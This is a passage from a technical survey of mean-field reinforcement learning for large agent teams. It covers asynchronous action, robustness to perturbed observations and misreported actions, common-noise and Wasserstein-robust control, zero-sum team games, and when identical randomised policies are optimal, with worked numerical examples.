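where $P_0$ describes how inactive agents move. Suppose 70 of 100 robots are in the left aisle, and a robot there crosses with probability 0.2 when it acts. Robots on the right stay put, as do inactive ones. If all 100 act, the expected share on the left falls to 56%. If ten act, it falls to 68.6%.

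The formula applies the same activity rate $B_t/N$ to every state, which is correct if the active agents are a random sample. But if all ten active agents are in the left aisle, two cross on average instead of 1.4. In many systems, whether an agent can act depends on its state. For example, a vehicle chooses again only after it arrives. The model then needs a separate activity rate for each state.

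The theory concerns an equilibrium of self-interested agents. Under conditions that limit how strongly the population affects itself, one of the $N$ agents can gain at most $C/\sqrt N$ by deviating. The constant $C$ does not depend on how many agents act at a time, but it does depend on the number of steps $T$. If agents act once each, one after another, then $T=N$ and $C$ may grow with the team, so the theorem alone does not guarantee that the gain is small.

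The paper's algorithm, TMF-PG, runs the policy, records the distributions and improves the policy while treating them as fixed. This calculates a selfish gradient, as in the two-route problem. One experiment shows how much reward a team can lose as a result. A hundred agents chose among five resources worth 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1.25 and 1.5, and each agent received the value of its resource minus the square of the share of agents using it. The average reward under TMF-PG was between 1.109 and 1.158, whether the agents chose one at a time, in batches or all together. For a very large population, the selfish equilibrium gives about 1.11 and a planner could reach about 1.17. A rule that always took the best resource at that moment earned 1.107 when agents chose one at a time, but 0.5 when they all chose at once, because they all took the same resource.

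In a second experiment, agents repeatedly joined one of five queues, and the most rewarding server slowed sharply when its queue was too long. TMF-PG earned 30% more than the short-sighted rule with 50 agents, 21% more with 100 and about 10% more with 150. The agents in these experiments observed $\mu_t$ exactly. *Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning without Synchrony* leaves estimating $\mu_t$ from local information to future work.

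### Observations that an adversary changes

Information usually goes missing by accident, but an attacker can choose the error that does the most harm. *RoMFAC* (Zhou and Liu, 2022) studies attacks that slightly change what an agent observes without changing the environment, so the agent chooses an action suited to a state other than the true one.

Let $\mathcal B_i(s)$ be the set of false observations that an attacker can show agent $i$ in state $s$. RoMFAC, a robust version of MF-AC, aims for the policy with the best value under the worst of them:

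$$\max_\theta\ \min_{\hat s_i\in\mathcal B_i(s)}\ \sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid\hat s_i,\bar a_i)\,\mathbb E\big[Q_i(s,a,\bar a_i)\big].$$

The policy takes the false observation $\hat s_i$ as input, while the Q-function uses the true state $s$. Only the actor needs protection from false observations, because the agents don't use the critic after training.

Instead of solving the inner minimisation directly, Zhou and Liu train against an action loss. Let $z$ be the most likely action given the true state. The loss is

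$$L_{\text{act}}(\theta)=\max_{\hat s_i\in\mathcal B_i(s)}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(z\mid\hat s_i,\bar a_i)\big].$$

The loss is 0.92 if the worst false observation lowers the probability of $z$ to 0.4, and 0.22 if the probability stays at 0.8. To find a bad observation, the algorithm starts from the true one and takes several small steps in the direction that increases the loss, staying within the attacker's limits. The actor then minimises $-J(\theta)+w\,L_{\text{act}}(\theta)$, where $J$ is its usual expected return and $w$ is the weight of the action loss.

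The observation that changes the action most isn't always the most harmful. Suppose three actions have values of 10, 9.9 and 0, and the agent normally takes the first. A false observation that moves 70% of the probability to the second action gives an action loss of 1.20 but lowers the expected value by only 0.07. One that moves 40% to the third gives an action loss of 0.51 but lowers the expected value by 4. The action loss also discourages useful randomness. In the two-route problem, each driver chooses either route with probability one half under the planner's optimal policy. This gives an action loss of 0.69 even without an attack, and training can lower it by sending everyone the same way.

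Choosing the weight $w$ is difficult because a large value makes training unstable and a small one has little effect. RoMFAC first trains with $w=0$ until the policy is stable. It then raises $w$ steadily to a maximum, holds it there, returns it to zero and repeats the cycle. Zhou and Liu used three cycles. They argue that returning $w$ to zero lets agents discover new behaviour while they become more robust.

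### Why an equilibrium may not exist

Zhou and Liu analyse these attacks by defining a state-adversarial stochastic game, in which an attacker can change the observations of some or all of the agents. They prove that this game may have no Nash equilibrium. *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?* (Han, Su and colleagues, 2022) proves a similar result for teams with a shared reward, where every agent has its own attacker. The difficulty is that the attackers adapt to the agents' policies. If their behaviour were fixed, this would be an ordinary problem of partial observation.

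Suppose a robot makes a single decision, earning 1 if it goes left in state 1 or right in state 2, and 0 otherwise. The attacker can make either state look like the other. Always going left guarantees a reward of 1 in state 1, and always going right guarantees 1 in state 2, but no policy can guarantee both. An equilibrium would have to be optimal against the attacker in every state at once, so none exists in this example.

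Han and colleagues propose the weaker goal of maximising the worst-case value averaged over the possible starting states. They prove that a policy achieving this always exists when there are finitely many states and actions. If the two states are equally likely, the robot's best worst-case average is one half, which it can achieve by ignoring its observation and always going left.

Zhou and Liu also show that an attack on one more agent does limited damage if the false observation barely changes that agent's action probabilities. The loss in value is at most

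$$2\Big(1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big)R_{\max}$$

times the largest change in the action distribution, measured in total variation, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward. At $\gamma=0.9$, this factor is 182 times $R_{\max}$. Two values can never differ by more than 20 times $R_{\max}$, so the bound is informative only if the action distribution changes by less than 0.11. A further theorem shows that the worst-case value for a fixed policy is unique. Zhou and Liu conclude that the worst attack is unique too and that the action loss converges, but neither follows, because different false observations can do equal harm.

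### Results with clean and perturbed observations

The main test was a battle between two teams of 64. The attacker knew the agents' networks and could change each entry of an observation by up to 0.075. The opposing team used a standard actor-critic method and saw true observations. SA-MFAC, another robust method in the comparison, keeps the weight $w$ fixed and gradually enlarges the perturbations during training. These are the shares of 50 battles won:

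| Agents attacked | MF-AC | SA-MFAC | RoMFAC, one cycle | RoMFAC, three cycles |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 66% | 52% | 52% | 100% |
| 16 | 24% | 36% | 54% | 86% |
| 32 | 0% | 34% | 46% | 88% |
| 64 | 0% | 24% | 26% | 90% |

With all 64 agents under adversarial attack, MF-AC killed 26 opponents on average and RoMFAC killed 63. MF-AC's agents stopped advancing together and began attacking empty squares. In a chase with 32 predators, an adversarial attack on all of them cut MF-AC's total reward from 3,674 to 1,089, while RoMFAC's fell only from 3,845 to 3,714.

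RoMFAC also did better without an attack, which is unusual for robust training. Longer training may be part of the reason, because each cycle in the published algorithm adds training rounds, so three cycles give RoMFAC more training than one would. It isn't the whole explanation, since a version of SA-MFAC with three cycles won only 30% of battles on clean observations. The test used the same kind of attack as training, so the results don't show how RoMFAC would perform against a different attacker.

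### Misreported actions and faulty agents

RoMFAC protects an agent against false observations of the state, but assumes that the mean action $\bar a_i$ is correct. Suppose instead that a share $\varepsilon$ of an agent's $n$ neighbours misreport their actions. If neighbour $j$ takes action $a_j$ and reports $a'_j$, the reported mean $\bar a'_i$ differs from the true one by

$$\bar a'_i-\bar a_i=\frac1n\sum_{j\ \text{misreports}}(a'_j-a_j).$$

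Each $a'_j-a_j$ has one entry of $+1$ and one of $-1$, so its total variation (half the sum of absolute values) is 1. There are $\varepsilon n$ such terms, each divided by $n$, so the mean action moves by at most $\varepsilon$ in total variation. It moves by exactly $\varepsilon$ if, for example, all the misreporting neighbours go left and report going right.

This protection depends on the encoding and the weights. If actions are numbers from 0 to 9 and the agent averages them, the mean can move by up to $9\varepsilon$. With unequal weights, $\varepsilon$ becomes the total weight of the misreporting neighbours. In the earlier example of a robot with ten neighbours, the nearest had a weight of 0.55, so a false report from that neighbour alone could move the average by up to 0.55. Small neighbourhoods are also vulnerable, since one misreporting neighbour out of four gives $\varepsilon = 0.25$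 with equal weights.

A small shift can change a decision if two actions have similar values. If each action's Q-value changes by at most $L$ per unit of total variation, the best action is certain to stay best after a shift of $\varepsilon$ only if it leads by more than $2L\varepsilon$. Where the reward has a threshold, $L$ can be very large. Suppose a crate moves only if at least 50 of a robot's 100 neighbours push. A robot that helps earns 1 if the crate moves, and loses 0.2 for the effort either way. If 48 neighbours push and four others falsely report pushing, the robot expects to earn 0.8 by helping but loses 0.2.

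The agents' reactions to one another can then enlarge the error. Suppose the grid game in which pointing up earns double is played with large neighbourhoods and a temperature of 1. Both actions have the same value when half the agents point up. If 5% of each agent's neighbours point up but report pointing down for a single step, every agent sees a share of 0.45 pointing up and points up with probability 0.35. The reports are accurate again at the next step, but the probability still falls to 0.15, and then to 0.01. The team ends up pointing down and earns about 2 per agent instead of about 4. Chance could also have moved the team away from an even split, but here the false reports determined the direction.

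When faulty agents report their actions accurately, the mean action is still correct, but the team no longer behaves as planned. Han and colleagues cite M3DDPG, which prepares for bad behaviour by training each agent as if all the others were adversaries. This is very cautious if only a few agents are faulty.

Permanent faults are especially misleading for agents that compute the population distribution rather than observe it. Suppose each robot in the left aisle should leave with probability 0.2 at every step, but 5% of them are stuck. After 20 steps, the model predicts that 1% are still there, when about 6% are. Observing the distribution reveals the difference, but it doesn't show that most of the remaining robots are stuck unless the planner records stuck robots as a separate type.

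## Wrong models, shared shocks and opposing teams

False observations mislead agents even when the environment behaves as the planner expects. The planner's model of the environment can also be wrong. Vehicles may be slower than assumed, a storm may hit the whole fleet, or another team may work against the fleet. Planning for the worst of these cases protects a team but reduces its reward when the worst does not happen.

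### Noise that does not average out

Suppose each of 100 delivery vehicles runs early or late by a random amount with variance 1. If the delays are independent, the fleet's average delay has a standard deviation of 0.10. If every pair of delays has a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation is 0.33. For $N$ vehicles and correlation $c$, it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(N-1)c}{N}}.$$

This falls towards zero as the fleet grows if the delays are independent, but it never falls below $\sqrt{0.1}$, or about 0.32, if they have a correlation of 0.1. Going from 100 vehicles to a million then barely reduces it.

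Delays are correlated when they have a shared cause, such as rain. Common noise is randomness of this kind, which hits all agents at once. If $\varepsilon^0_{t+1}$ is the shared shock, the population moves from $\mu_t$ to

$$\mu_{t+1}=\Phi(\mu_t,h_t,\varepsilon^0_{t+1}),$$

where $h_t$ is the planner's decision rule. Once the shock is known, the agents' own noise averages out as before. But the shock itself is random, so the population distribution is random too, even with infinitely many agents. In the two-aisle warehouse, 70% of the robots start on the left and 57.96% remain there after one step. If the passage is closed with probability 0.1, the share on the left is 70% one time in ten and 57.96% otherwise. The expected share is 59.2%, which never occurs.

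The planner therefore has to average over future values, not over future distributions:

$$Q(\mu,h)=\bar r(\mu,h)+\gamma\,\mathbb E\Big[\max_{h'}Q\big(\Phi(\mu,h,\varepsilon^0),h'\big)\Big].$$

Suppose a shock leaves either 30% or 70% of the fleet in one aisle, with equal probability, and the loss is the squared distance from an even split. The loss is 0.04 in both cases, but a planner who looks only at the expected distribution predicts a loss of zero.

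This equation is enough if the planner knows the dynamics and the probability of each shock. Otherwise, a cautious planner can look for the policy that does best in the worst case within some limits, and those limits determine what the team is protected against.

### A disturbance treated as an opponent

Zaman, Laurière and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, study teams with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, like the drone swarm that steers towards its centre and its target. With a one-dimensional state, agent $i$ moves according to

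$$x^i_{t+1}=Ax^i_t+\bar A\bar x_t+Bu^i_t+\bar B\bar u_t+d^i_t+\bar d_t+\omega^i_t+\omega^0_t.$$

Here $u^i_t$ is the agent's action, and $\bar x_t$, $\bar u_t$ and $\bar d_t$ are team averages. The agent's own noise $\omega^i_t$ and the common noise $\omega^0_t$ have known distributions, but the disturbance $d^i_t$ does not. Because the disturbance may depend on the agent's state and the team's average state, it can represent an error in the model. For example, if the true value of $A$ is 1.1 and the planner uses 1, the missing $0.1x^i_t$ acts as a disturbance.

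The cost $C$ adds up the squared deviations of states and actions from their averages, plus the squares of the averages themselves. The noise index $W$ does the same for the disturbances and the noise. The planner looks for a policy that guarantees

$$C\le\kappa^2W$$

for every disturbance. The constant $\kappa$ is the attenuation level, and a smaller value is a stronger guarantee. At $\kappa=2$, the cost can never exceed four times the noise index. Finding the policy is equivalent to a game against an opponent who chooses the disturbance to raise the team's cost but pays $\kappa^2$ for each unit of squared disturbance.

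The game splits into two smaller ones. Write $y^i=x^i-\bar x$ for an agent's deviation from the mean. Deviations and the mean follow separate equations and have separate costs, so the planner can solve for each alone. For the deviations, let $Q$ be the weight on a squared deviation and $M_t$ the worst-case future cost per unit of squared deviation at time $t$. Starting from $M_T=Q$ at the end,

$$M_t=Q+\frac{A^2M_{t+1}}{1+(B^2-\kappa^{-2})M_{t+1}}.$$

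The solution exists if $\kappa^2>M_t$ at every step. A disturbance $d$ adds roughly $M_td^2$ to the team's future cost, and the opponent incurs a penalty of $\kappa^2d^2$ for it. If $M_t$ is larger than $\kappa^2$, the opponent can gain without limit by increasing $d$, so no policy gives the guarantee.

Take $A=B=Q=1$ and two steps, so that $M_2=1$. At $\kappa=2$,

$$M_1=1+\frac1{1+0.75}\approx1.57.$$

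Both values are below $\kappa^2=4$, so a solution exists. An agent should correct 72% of its deviation at the first step and 57% at the second. A planner who ignores disturbances would correct 60% and 50%.

At $\kappa=1.2$, $M_1$ is about 1.77, which is more than $\kappa^2=1.44$, so no policy can guarantee this level. For two steps, $\kappa$ must be above 1.31, and for very long horizons this limit rises to $\sqrt2$, or about 1.41.

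The stronger corrections at $\kappa=2$ are not free. These are the total costs for an agent that starts 1 above the mean, without random noise:

| Disturbance at each step | Ordinary policy | Robust policy, $\kappa=2$ |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 1.60 | 1.64 |
| 0.5 away from the mean | 3.28 | 3.02 |
| 0.5 towards the mean | 1.68 | 1.94 |

The robust policy's cost is 2% higher without a disturbance and 8% lower with a harmful one. The policy also does worse when the disturbance is helpful, because it overcorrects.

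The published solution for the mean contains a mistake that makes the team look safer than it is. If all agents experience the same disturbance $d$, then the mean disturbance $\bar d$ is also $d$, and the dynamics add $2d$. Zaman and colleagues include this factor of 2 in one line and drop it in the next. With the same numbers for the mean as for the deviations, the two-step limit is about 2.61 instead of 1.31. A team that relies on $\kappa=2$ is therefore protected against disturbances that differ between agents, but not against a shared one, which averaging does not remove.

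A viable level must also cover the known noise and the random starting states, which the noise index leaves out. In the example at $\kappa=2$, the deviations satisfy this second condition if the variance of the starting states is at most 3.2 times the variance of the noise at each step. For a team of $N$ agents, the guarantee requires a further margin proportional to $T/N$. This margin is small because the agents' independent noise adds only $1/N$ of a single agent's variance to the team average.

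### Learning the robust policy backwards

If the planner does not know $A$, $B$ and the other constants, the recursion is no help. Adjusting the policies for all steps at once by gradient methods is unreliable, because the cost is neither convex in the team's policy nor concave in the opponent's. Zaman and colleagues' algorithm, receding-horizon gradient descent ascent (RGDA), avoids this by working backwards:

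1. It starts with the last step and estimates gradients from small random changes to the policies.
2. It moves the team's policy in the direction that lowers the cost and the opponent's in the direction that raises it, until both settle.
3. It fixes these policies and does the same for the step before.

Each single-step problem is convex for the team and concave for the opponent, as long as the later steps are solved accurately enough to keep $M_{t+1}$ below $\kappa^2$. The number of gradient steps then grows only logarithmically with the required accuracy. The number of trials used to estimate each gradient grows in proportion to the inverse of the permitted error.

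In a test with 1,000 agents, two-dimensional states and three time steps, the error in the policies fell, but noisily. Each gradient used 50,000 random changes, and the algorithm took 1,000 gradient steps per time step, or about 300 million cost evaluations in total for the two players. With exact gradients, RGDA converged much faster than a method that updates all time steps together. The other method's policies first moved away from the solution until they hit an imposed limit, and this delay grew with the horizon. These tests measured the distance to the correct policies, but did not compare a team's costs under a disturbance with those of an ordinary policy.

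The model leaves out anything that is not roughly linear, such as collisions, speed limits or a passage that slows down as it fills. *Robust mean field control* (Liao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) goes beyond linear dynamics and quadratic costs. Its opponent chooses both a random process and non-random parameters, such as an unknown constant in the model. An error in such a constant affects the whole population in the same way, so it does not average out. The theory is in continuous time and is applied to selling large financial holdings. It provides equations for the best policy rather than a way to learn one from experience.

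### Uncertain odds of a shared shock

A planner may know what each shock does and still have the wrong odds, for instance after estimating the frequency of storms from a few years of data. Laurière, Neufeld and Park (2026), in *Robust Q-Learning for Mean-Field Control under Wasserstein Uncertainty in Common Noise*, let the opponent choose these odds at every step, within limits. If $\hat p$ is the planner's estimate, the permitted distributions form a Wasserstein ball of radius $\rho$:

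$$\mathcal B_\rho=\{p: W(p,\hat p)\le\rho\}.$$

In its simplest form, $W$ is the same distance as in Mekkaoui and Pham's bound, but it measures how far probability moves between shocks instead of how far agents move. Suppose the shock is −1, 0 or 1, with estimated probabilities 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. With $\rho=0.2$, the opponent can move a probability of 0.2 from 0 to −1, or 0.1 from 1 to −1, which is twice as far. To make the bad shock, −1, certain, the opponent would need $\rho=1$.

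The best worst-case values satisfy

$$Q(\mu,h)=\bar r(\mu,h)+\gamma\min_{p\in\mathcal B_\rho}\mathbb E_{\varepsilon^0\sim p}\Big[\max_{h'}Q\big(\Phi(\mu,h,\varepsilon^0),h'\big)\Big].$$

At $\rho=0$ this is the ordinary equation for common noise.

The minimum is awkward for a learner, who can draw shocks from the estimated distribution but not from the unknown worst one. A duality theorem replaces the search over distributions with a search over one number, $\lambda$, the price of moving probability by one unit of distance. If $f(e)$ is the future value after shock $e$, then

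$$\min_{p\in\mathcal B_\rho}\mathbb E_p[f]=\max_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\mathbb E_{e\sim\hat p}\Big[\min_{e'}\big(f(e')+\lambda|e-e'|\big)\Big]-\lambda\rho\Big\}.$$

Suppose the values after shocks of −1, 0 and 1 are 2, 6 and 7, and the expected value under $\hat p$ is 5.7. Moving probability from 0 to −1 lowers the expected value by 4 per unit of distance, while moving it from 1 to −1 lowers it by 2.5. With $\rho=0.2$, the worst case is therefore $5.7-0.2\times4=4.9$. The right-hand side gives the same value at $\lambda=4$, using only the estimated probabilities.

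The algorithm divides population distributions and decision rules into a finite grid, as Gu and colleagues do. At each update it finds the best $\lambda$, draws a shock from $\hat p$ and moves one table entry towards the resulting target. Finding $\lambda$ requires the population distribution that every possible shock would produce, not only the one drawn, so the method is closer to planning with a simulator than to learning from experience alone.

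Laurière and colleagues prove that the table converges to the correct values, apart from an error proportional to the grid spacing. After $T$ updates, the remaining error is of order $\sqrt{\log T/T^w}$, where $w$ is between 1/2 and 1 and sets how quickly the learning rate falls. The proof requires a discount factor below 1/3, so a reward three steps ahead counts for less than 4% of the same reward now. The three main experiments use discount factors of 0.5 or 0.9, so the theorem does not cover them.

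One experiment simulates banks that are distressed, normal or well capitalised, with a shared shock that raises or lowers their capital. The other two simulate epidemics in which the planner can order distancing and the shared shock is the transmission rate. The simpler epidemic has only susceptible and infected people, and the other adds exposed and recovered people. Laurière and colleagues trained policies with different radii, then tested them when the true odds were worse than estimated. In the table, "worst" means that the bad shock always occurred, and "halfway" is an equal mixture of the estimated and worst odds. Rewards are averages over 20 runs, and higher is better.

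| Task | True odds | Reward at $\rho=0$ | Best reported reward | Its radius |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Banks | Worst | −5.119 | −3.230 | 0.6 |
| Simple epidemic | Halfway | −1.089 | −1.080 | 0.03 |
| Simple epidemic | Worst | −1.175 | −1.138 | 0.75 |
| Larger epidemic | Halfway | −2.680 | −2.641 | 0.15 |
| Larger epidemic | Worst | −2.775 | −2.650 | 0.5 |

The robust policies reduced losses by 37% for the banks but by less than 5% in the epidemics. The 37% partly reflects incomplete learning, because the ordinary policy was still further from its ideal version than the robust policies were from theirs. When the estimated odds were correct, a large radius lowered the banks' reward.

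The best radius was also always smaller than the true error in the odds. In the epidemics, the halfway odds are 0.46 from the estimate, but the best radii were 0.03 and 0.15. In the simple epidemic, a radius of 1 gave −1.098 at these odds, which is worse than no protection. A planner who sets the radius to the largest error that seems possible may therefore be too cautious.

The opponent can change only the probabilities of shocks on a fixed list. In the epidemics, the transmission rate is 0.5, 0.81 or 1.8, so the planner cannot prepare for a rate of 3 at any radius. The method also assumes the planner is right about each agent's own noise and about how the population responds to each shock.

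### Another team as the opponent

An opposing team also chooses what is worst for the planner, but it has to act through agents of its own. Guan, Afshari and Tsiotras (2023), in *Zero-Sum Games between Large-Population Teams*, study two teams, Blue and Red, whose distributions over states are $\mu$ and $\nu$. At each step Blue receives $r(\mu,\nu)$ and Red receives the negative of it. Every agent sees its own state and both distributions. Blue looks for the policy with the best guaranteed total,

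$$\max_{\text{Blue}}\ \min_{\text{Red}}\ \mathbb E\Big[\sum_t r(\mu_t,\nu_t)\Big].$$

Blue's agents can no longer compute the distributions in advance, because $\nu$ depends on choices that Red has not made yet. They have to observe both teams and respond.

With infinitely many agents on each side, the problem becomes a game between two imaginary coordinators, each of which gives its whole team one decision rule. A rule moves a team predictably, so choosing a rule amounts to choosing the team's next distribution from those it can reach. The coordinators can work backwards from the final step over these distributions, which usually have fewer dimensions than the rules.

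Blue may give all its own agents the same rule, but it might underestimate Red by assuming that Red does the same. Guan and colleagues show that this risk is small for large teams. Suppose Red has 100 agents in one place and orders 50 to move and 50 to stay. A shared rule that moves each agent with probability one half produces the same distribution on average, with a typical error of about four percentage points. In general, a shared rule can match the next state distribution produced by any set of individual rules to within $\frac S2\cdot\frac1{\sqrt N}$ in total variation, where $S$ is the number of states and $N$ is the size of the team.

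Blue's policy from the infinite game therefore secures a value within order $1/\sqrt{\min(N_1,N_2)}$ of Blue's best guarantee, where $N_1$ and $N_2$ are the team sizes, even if every Red agent follows a different policy. A small Red team weakens this result however large Blue is. The proof requires rewards and dynamics that change at a limited rate, and Guan and colleagues use a discontinuous example to show that this condition is necessary.

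The two-team game may have no equilibrium. In one example, Blue wants as many agents as possible at one of two places after two steps. Blue can guarantee a share of at least 0.5298, while Red can only guarantee that the share is at most 0.5384. The two values differ because whichever coordinator commits first gives the other something to exploit. Large teams are especially vulnerable because their agents' individual random choices average out. If each Blue agent tosses a coin to choose between two gates, Red knows that half will arrive at each. If the whole team follows one shared coin toss, Red can't tell which gate to defend, so common noise can be useful to a team that has an opponent. Guan and colleagues don't have their coordinators randomise in this way, but they prove that an equilibrium value still exists if agents' movements don't depend on one another and the reward is concave in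 Blue's distribution and convex in Red's.

### Training two teams against each other

Working backwards over a grid of distributions is practical only when there are few states. Jeloka, Guan and Tsiotras (2025), in *Learning Large-Scale Competitive Team Behaviors with Mean-Field Interactions*, train neural networks instead. Their algorithm, MF-MAPPO, is a version of PPO in which each team has one actor and one critic. All members of a team share the actor, which takes the agent's own state and both teams' distributions as input. The critic takes only the two distributions, which is enough because the reward depends only on them and teammates follow the same policy.

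MF-MAPPO learns in a simulator with a finite number of agents and does not need exact equations for an infinite population. Jeloka and colleagues prove that its policy gradients approach those of the infinite game as the teams grow. They also claim that a policy within $\epsilon$ of the optimum for one pair of teams stays within $\epsilon$ for larger teams in the same ratio, which is false as stated. Suppose the Blue team has one agent, which can go left or right, and Blue loses the squared difference between its share on the left and 30%. The best policy is always to go right, at a loss of 0.09. A team of 1,000 agents using that policy also loses 0.09, but would lose only 0.0002 if each agent went left with probability 0.3. The result needs an extra error term that depends on the size of the training teams.

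The first test was a version of rock-paper-scissors with a known solution. Each agent holds one of the three positions and can stay or move from rock to paper, paper to scissors or scissors to rock. Blue's agents all start at rock and Red's at paper. Red's best first move is to send a third of its agents to scissors. A Blue agent that stays at rock then loses to two thirds of Red and beats one third, while one that moves to paper ties with two thirds and loses to one third, so both choices give an average score of −1/3. From the next step on, both teams can spread evenly and score zero.

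MF-MAPPO scored −0.331 after 2 hours and 17 minutes of training. Jeloka and colleagues adapted three other versions of PPO for comparison, which scored nearly the same, between −0.342 and −0.313, but took up to 3 hours and 21 minutes. MF-MAPPO's small critic therefore saved some time. DDPG-MFTG, an earlier method for such games, had not reached the solution after almost 61 hours.

Differences were larger in a battle between teams of 100 on a 4×4 grid. Blue tries to reach target cells, and an agent is more likely to be disabled the more its opponents outnumber its team in its cell. Against Red agents trained with MF-MAPPO, Blue scored 76.3 with MF-MAPPO, 62.0 with the best of the adapted methods and 0 with DDPG-MFTG. Every Blue team had its lowest score against MF-MAPPO's Red team, except DDPG-MFTG's, which scored 0 against every opponent. On an 8×8 grid, some Blue agents moved towards one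 target and then switched to another, and Red split its agents to cover both, although all members of a team followed the same policy.

In a second game, Red is a virus and Blue tries to stay healthy. MF-MAPPO again produced the strongest Blue team, but one of the adapted methods produced a Red team that did more damage to the weak DDPG-MFTG Blue team than MF-MAPPO's Red team did. Jeloka and colleagues attribute this to MF-MAPPO learning a cautious policy, which is safe against strong opponents but takes less advantage of weak ones.

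None of these matches tests the worst case. The opponents were policies produced by training, and a Red team trained specifically to beat a fixed Blue policy might perform better against it.

Agents may also have to estimate where the opposing team is. Jeloka and colleagues therefore add a penalty during training that keeps the action probabilities from changing sharply with the distributions. In the battle, agents combine what they see with estimates from nearby teammates over several rounds of communication. If every estimate is within $\epsilon$ of the truth in total variation, the total reward changes by at most a constant times $\epsilon$, plus a term of order $1/\sqrt N$, where $N$ is again the size of the smaller team. In the experiments, the average change was 4.56 with three rounds of communication, 4.97 with five, 4.69 with ten and 4.53 with twelve. These differences are well within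 the margins of error, so the clearer benefit of more communication was less variation between runs.

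## When the best team plan needs agents to act differently

Mean-field control usually gives identical agents one policy. But the best plan for a finite team may require identical agents to act differently, and a shared policy then leaves the division of work to chance. The resulting loss is often small in a large team. However, if there are several good plans and each agent picks one separately, adding agents doesn't reduce the loss.

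### Two agents and two places

Bayraktar and Kara illustrate the problem with two agents that can each be in place 0 or place 1. An agent's action is the place it goes to next. The team receives a penalty of 0.5 at every step when the agents are together and none when they are apart. Both start in place 0, so they can't avoid the first penalty. If agent 1 then always goes to place 0 and agent 2 to place 1, they receive no more penalties, and the total is 0.5.

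Agents that share a policy can't be sure of separating. They are in the same place with the same information, so both have the same probability $p$ of going to place 1. They choose independently and therefore separate with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is at most one half. Once they are apart, each can stay where it is, because its own position now distinguishes it from the other. With $p=1/2$ and a discount factor of 0.9, the total cost $V$ satisfies

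$$V=\tfrac12+0.9\cdot\tfrac12\,V,$$

so $V$ is about 0.91, which is 0.41 above the optimum.

Bayraktar and Kara use a stricter definition of a symmetric policy, in which both agents apply the same function to the ordered pair of positions. When agent 1 is in place 0 and agent 2 is in place 1, this function gives both agents the same probabilities, so it can't guarantee that both stay where they are. Their best option is to toss coins at every step. The expected cost is then 1/4 at each later step and 2.75 in total, which is 2.25 above the optimum. The smaller loss, under the less strict definition, is the relevant one for mean-field control, where each agent's policy takes its own state as an input.

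Without randomness, the agents would stay together forever. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen, 2026) traces this to Dana Angluin's 1980 theorem that identical, anonymous processors cannot break a symmetry between them by a deterministic procedure.

### What changes in a larger team

Suppose $N$ agents have to split evenly between the two places, and the penalty is the distance between the actual share in place 0 and one half. If each agent chooses by tossing a fair coin, the expected penalty is about $0.4/\sqrt N$, as it was for drivers choosing between two routes. If $N$ is even, telling each agent where to go would reduce the penalty to zero.

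Agents that observe the distribution can also correct the split at the next step. If 54 of 100 agents are in place 0, each of those 54 can move with probability 4/54, which lowers the average error from 0.04 to 0.015.

The loss shrinks with $N$ because one agent in the wrong place changes the cost by only $1/N$. But if exactly one agent has to lead, a shared policy does best when each agent volunteers with probability $1/N$. It then produces exactly one leader with probability 0.5 in a team of two and 0.37 in a team of 100, and this probability does not rise in larger teams.

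A shared policy does even worse if particular agents have to act differently. In an example from *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a team earns 1 if the first half of its members all choose one of two actions and the second half all choose the other. With $N$ agents, the best shared policy earns $2/2^N$ on average, which is about 0.002 for ten agents. If the team only needed five agents on each action, no matter which five, agents choosing by coin toss would succeed 25% of the time. The example is therefore not a fair test of mean-field control, which assumes that it doesn't matter which agents take which action.

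### Exchangeable plans and independent agents

Sanjari, Saldi and Yüksel (2024), in *Optimality of Symmetric Independent Policies under Decentralized Mean-Field Information Sharing*, study teams of exchangeable agents whose states and actions lie in closed, bounded sets and whose costs and dynamics are continuous. For a finite team whose members see everything, they show that some optimal policy is exchangeable, meaning that swapping the agents leaves the joint probabilities of their states and actions unchanged. They prove this by assigning the roles in any optimal policy to the agents at random, which can't change the expected cost.

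In the two-agent example, one coin toss for the whole team decides which agent goes to place 0. Each agent then goes to each place with probability one half, but their choices are perfectly negatively correlated. Agents that randomise independently can't reproduce this correlation. Sanjari and colleagues use nearly the same example, with two steps and squared distances, and find a cost of 0.75 for the best shared policy and 0.5 for the best plan.

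This correlation weakens as the team grows. If exactly half of $N$ agents go to each place, the correlation between any two agents' choices is $-1/(N-1)$, which is $-1$ for two agents and about $-0.01$ for 100. In an infinite exchangeable population, choices can't be negatively correlated. By de Finetti's theorem, they are independent once the value of some shared random variable is known. The team's expected reward is an average over the values of this variable, so it can't exceed the expected reward at the best value, which the planner can fix in advance.

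Sanjari and colleagues make this argument rigorous and prove that, in the infinite population, identical and independent policies are optimal even among plans that give agents different instructions. Each agent needs to know only its own state and the population distribution. The same policy is nearly optimal for a large finite team. This result is stronger than Gu and colleagues' guarantee, which compares the policy only with other shared policies. Sanjari and colleagues prove no rate of convergence because they lack one for correlated plans. Bayraktar and Kara obtain an error term of order $1/\sqrt N$ against the same benchmark, but they require stricter limits on how fast costs and dynamics change.

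A planner for a finite team could also optimise over counts, such as "50 of the 100 agents in this state should move". Bayraktar, Bäuerle and Kara (2023) show in *Finite Approximations for Mean Field Type Multi-Agent Control and Their Near Optimality* that this does not reduce the best performance the team can achieve. However, carrying out the plan may require agents to follow different policies, which is hard to coordinate in a large team. The infinite-population solution avoids this by giving every agent the same randomised policy.

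### When one policy is enough for a small team

Identical policies are optimal for some small teams. Suppose two identical generators must together supply 10 megawatts, and each one's fuel cost is the square of its output in megawatts. Having one supply all 10 costs 100, while having each supply 5 costs 50. Sanjari and Yüksel (2019) prove in *Optimal Policies for Convex Symmetric Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Their Mean-Field Limit* that identical policies are optimal for a team of any size if the expected cost is convex in the agents' policies. Under this condition, averaging the policies over all reorderings of the agents gives every agent the same policy without raising the cost.

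A fixed cost can reverse the result. If switching on a generator costs 60, one generator at full load costs 160 and two at half load cost 170. In the two-place example, an agent can't be halfway between the places, and averaging the two best plans gives the coin-toss policy, which is worse than either.

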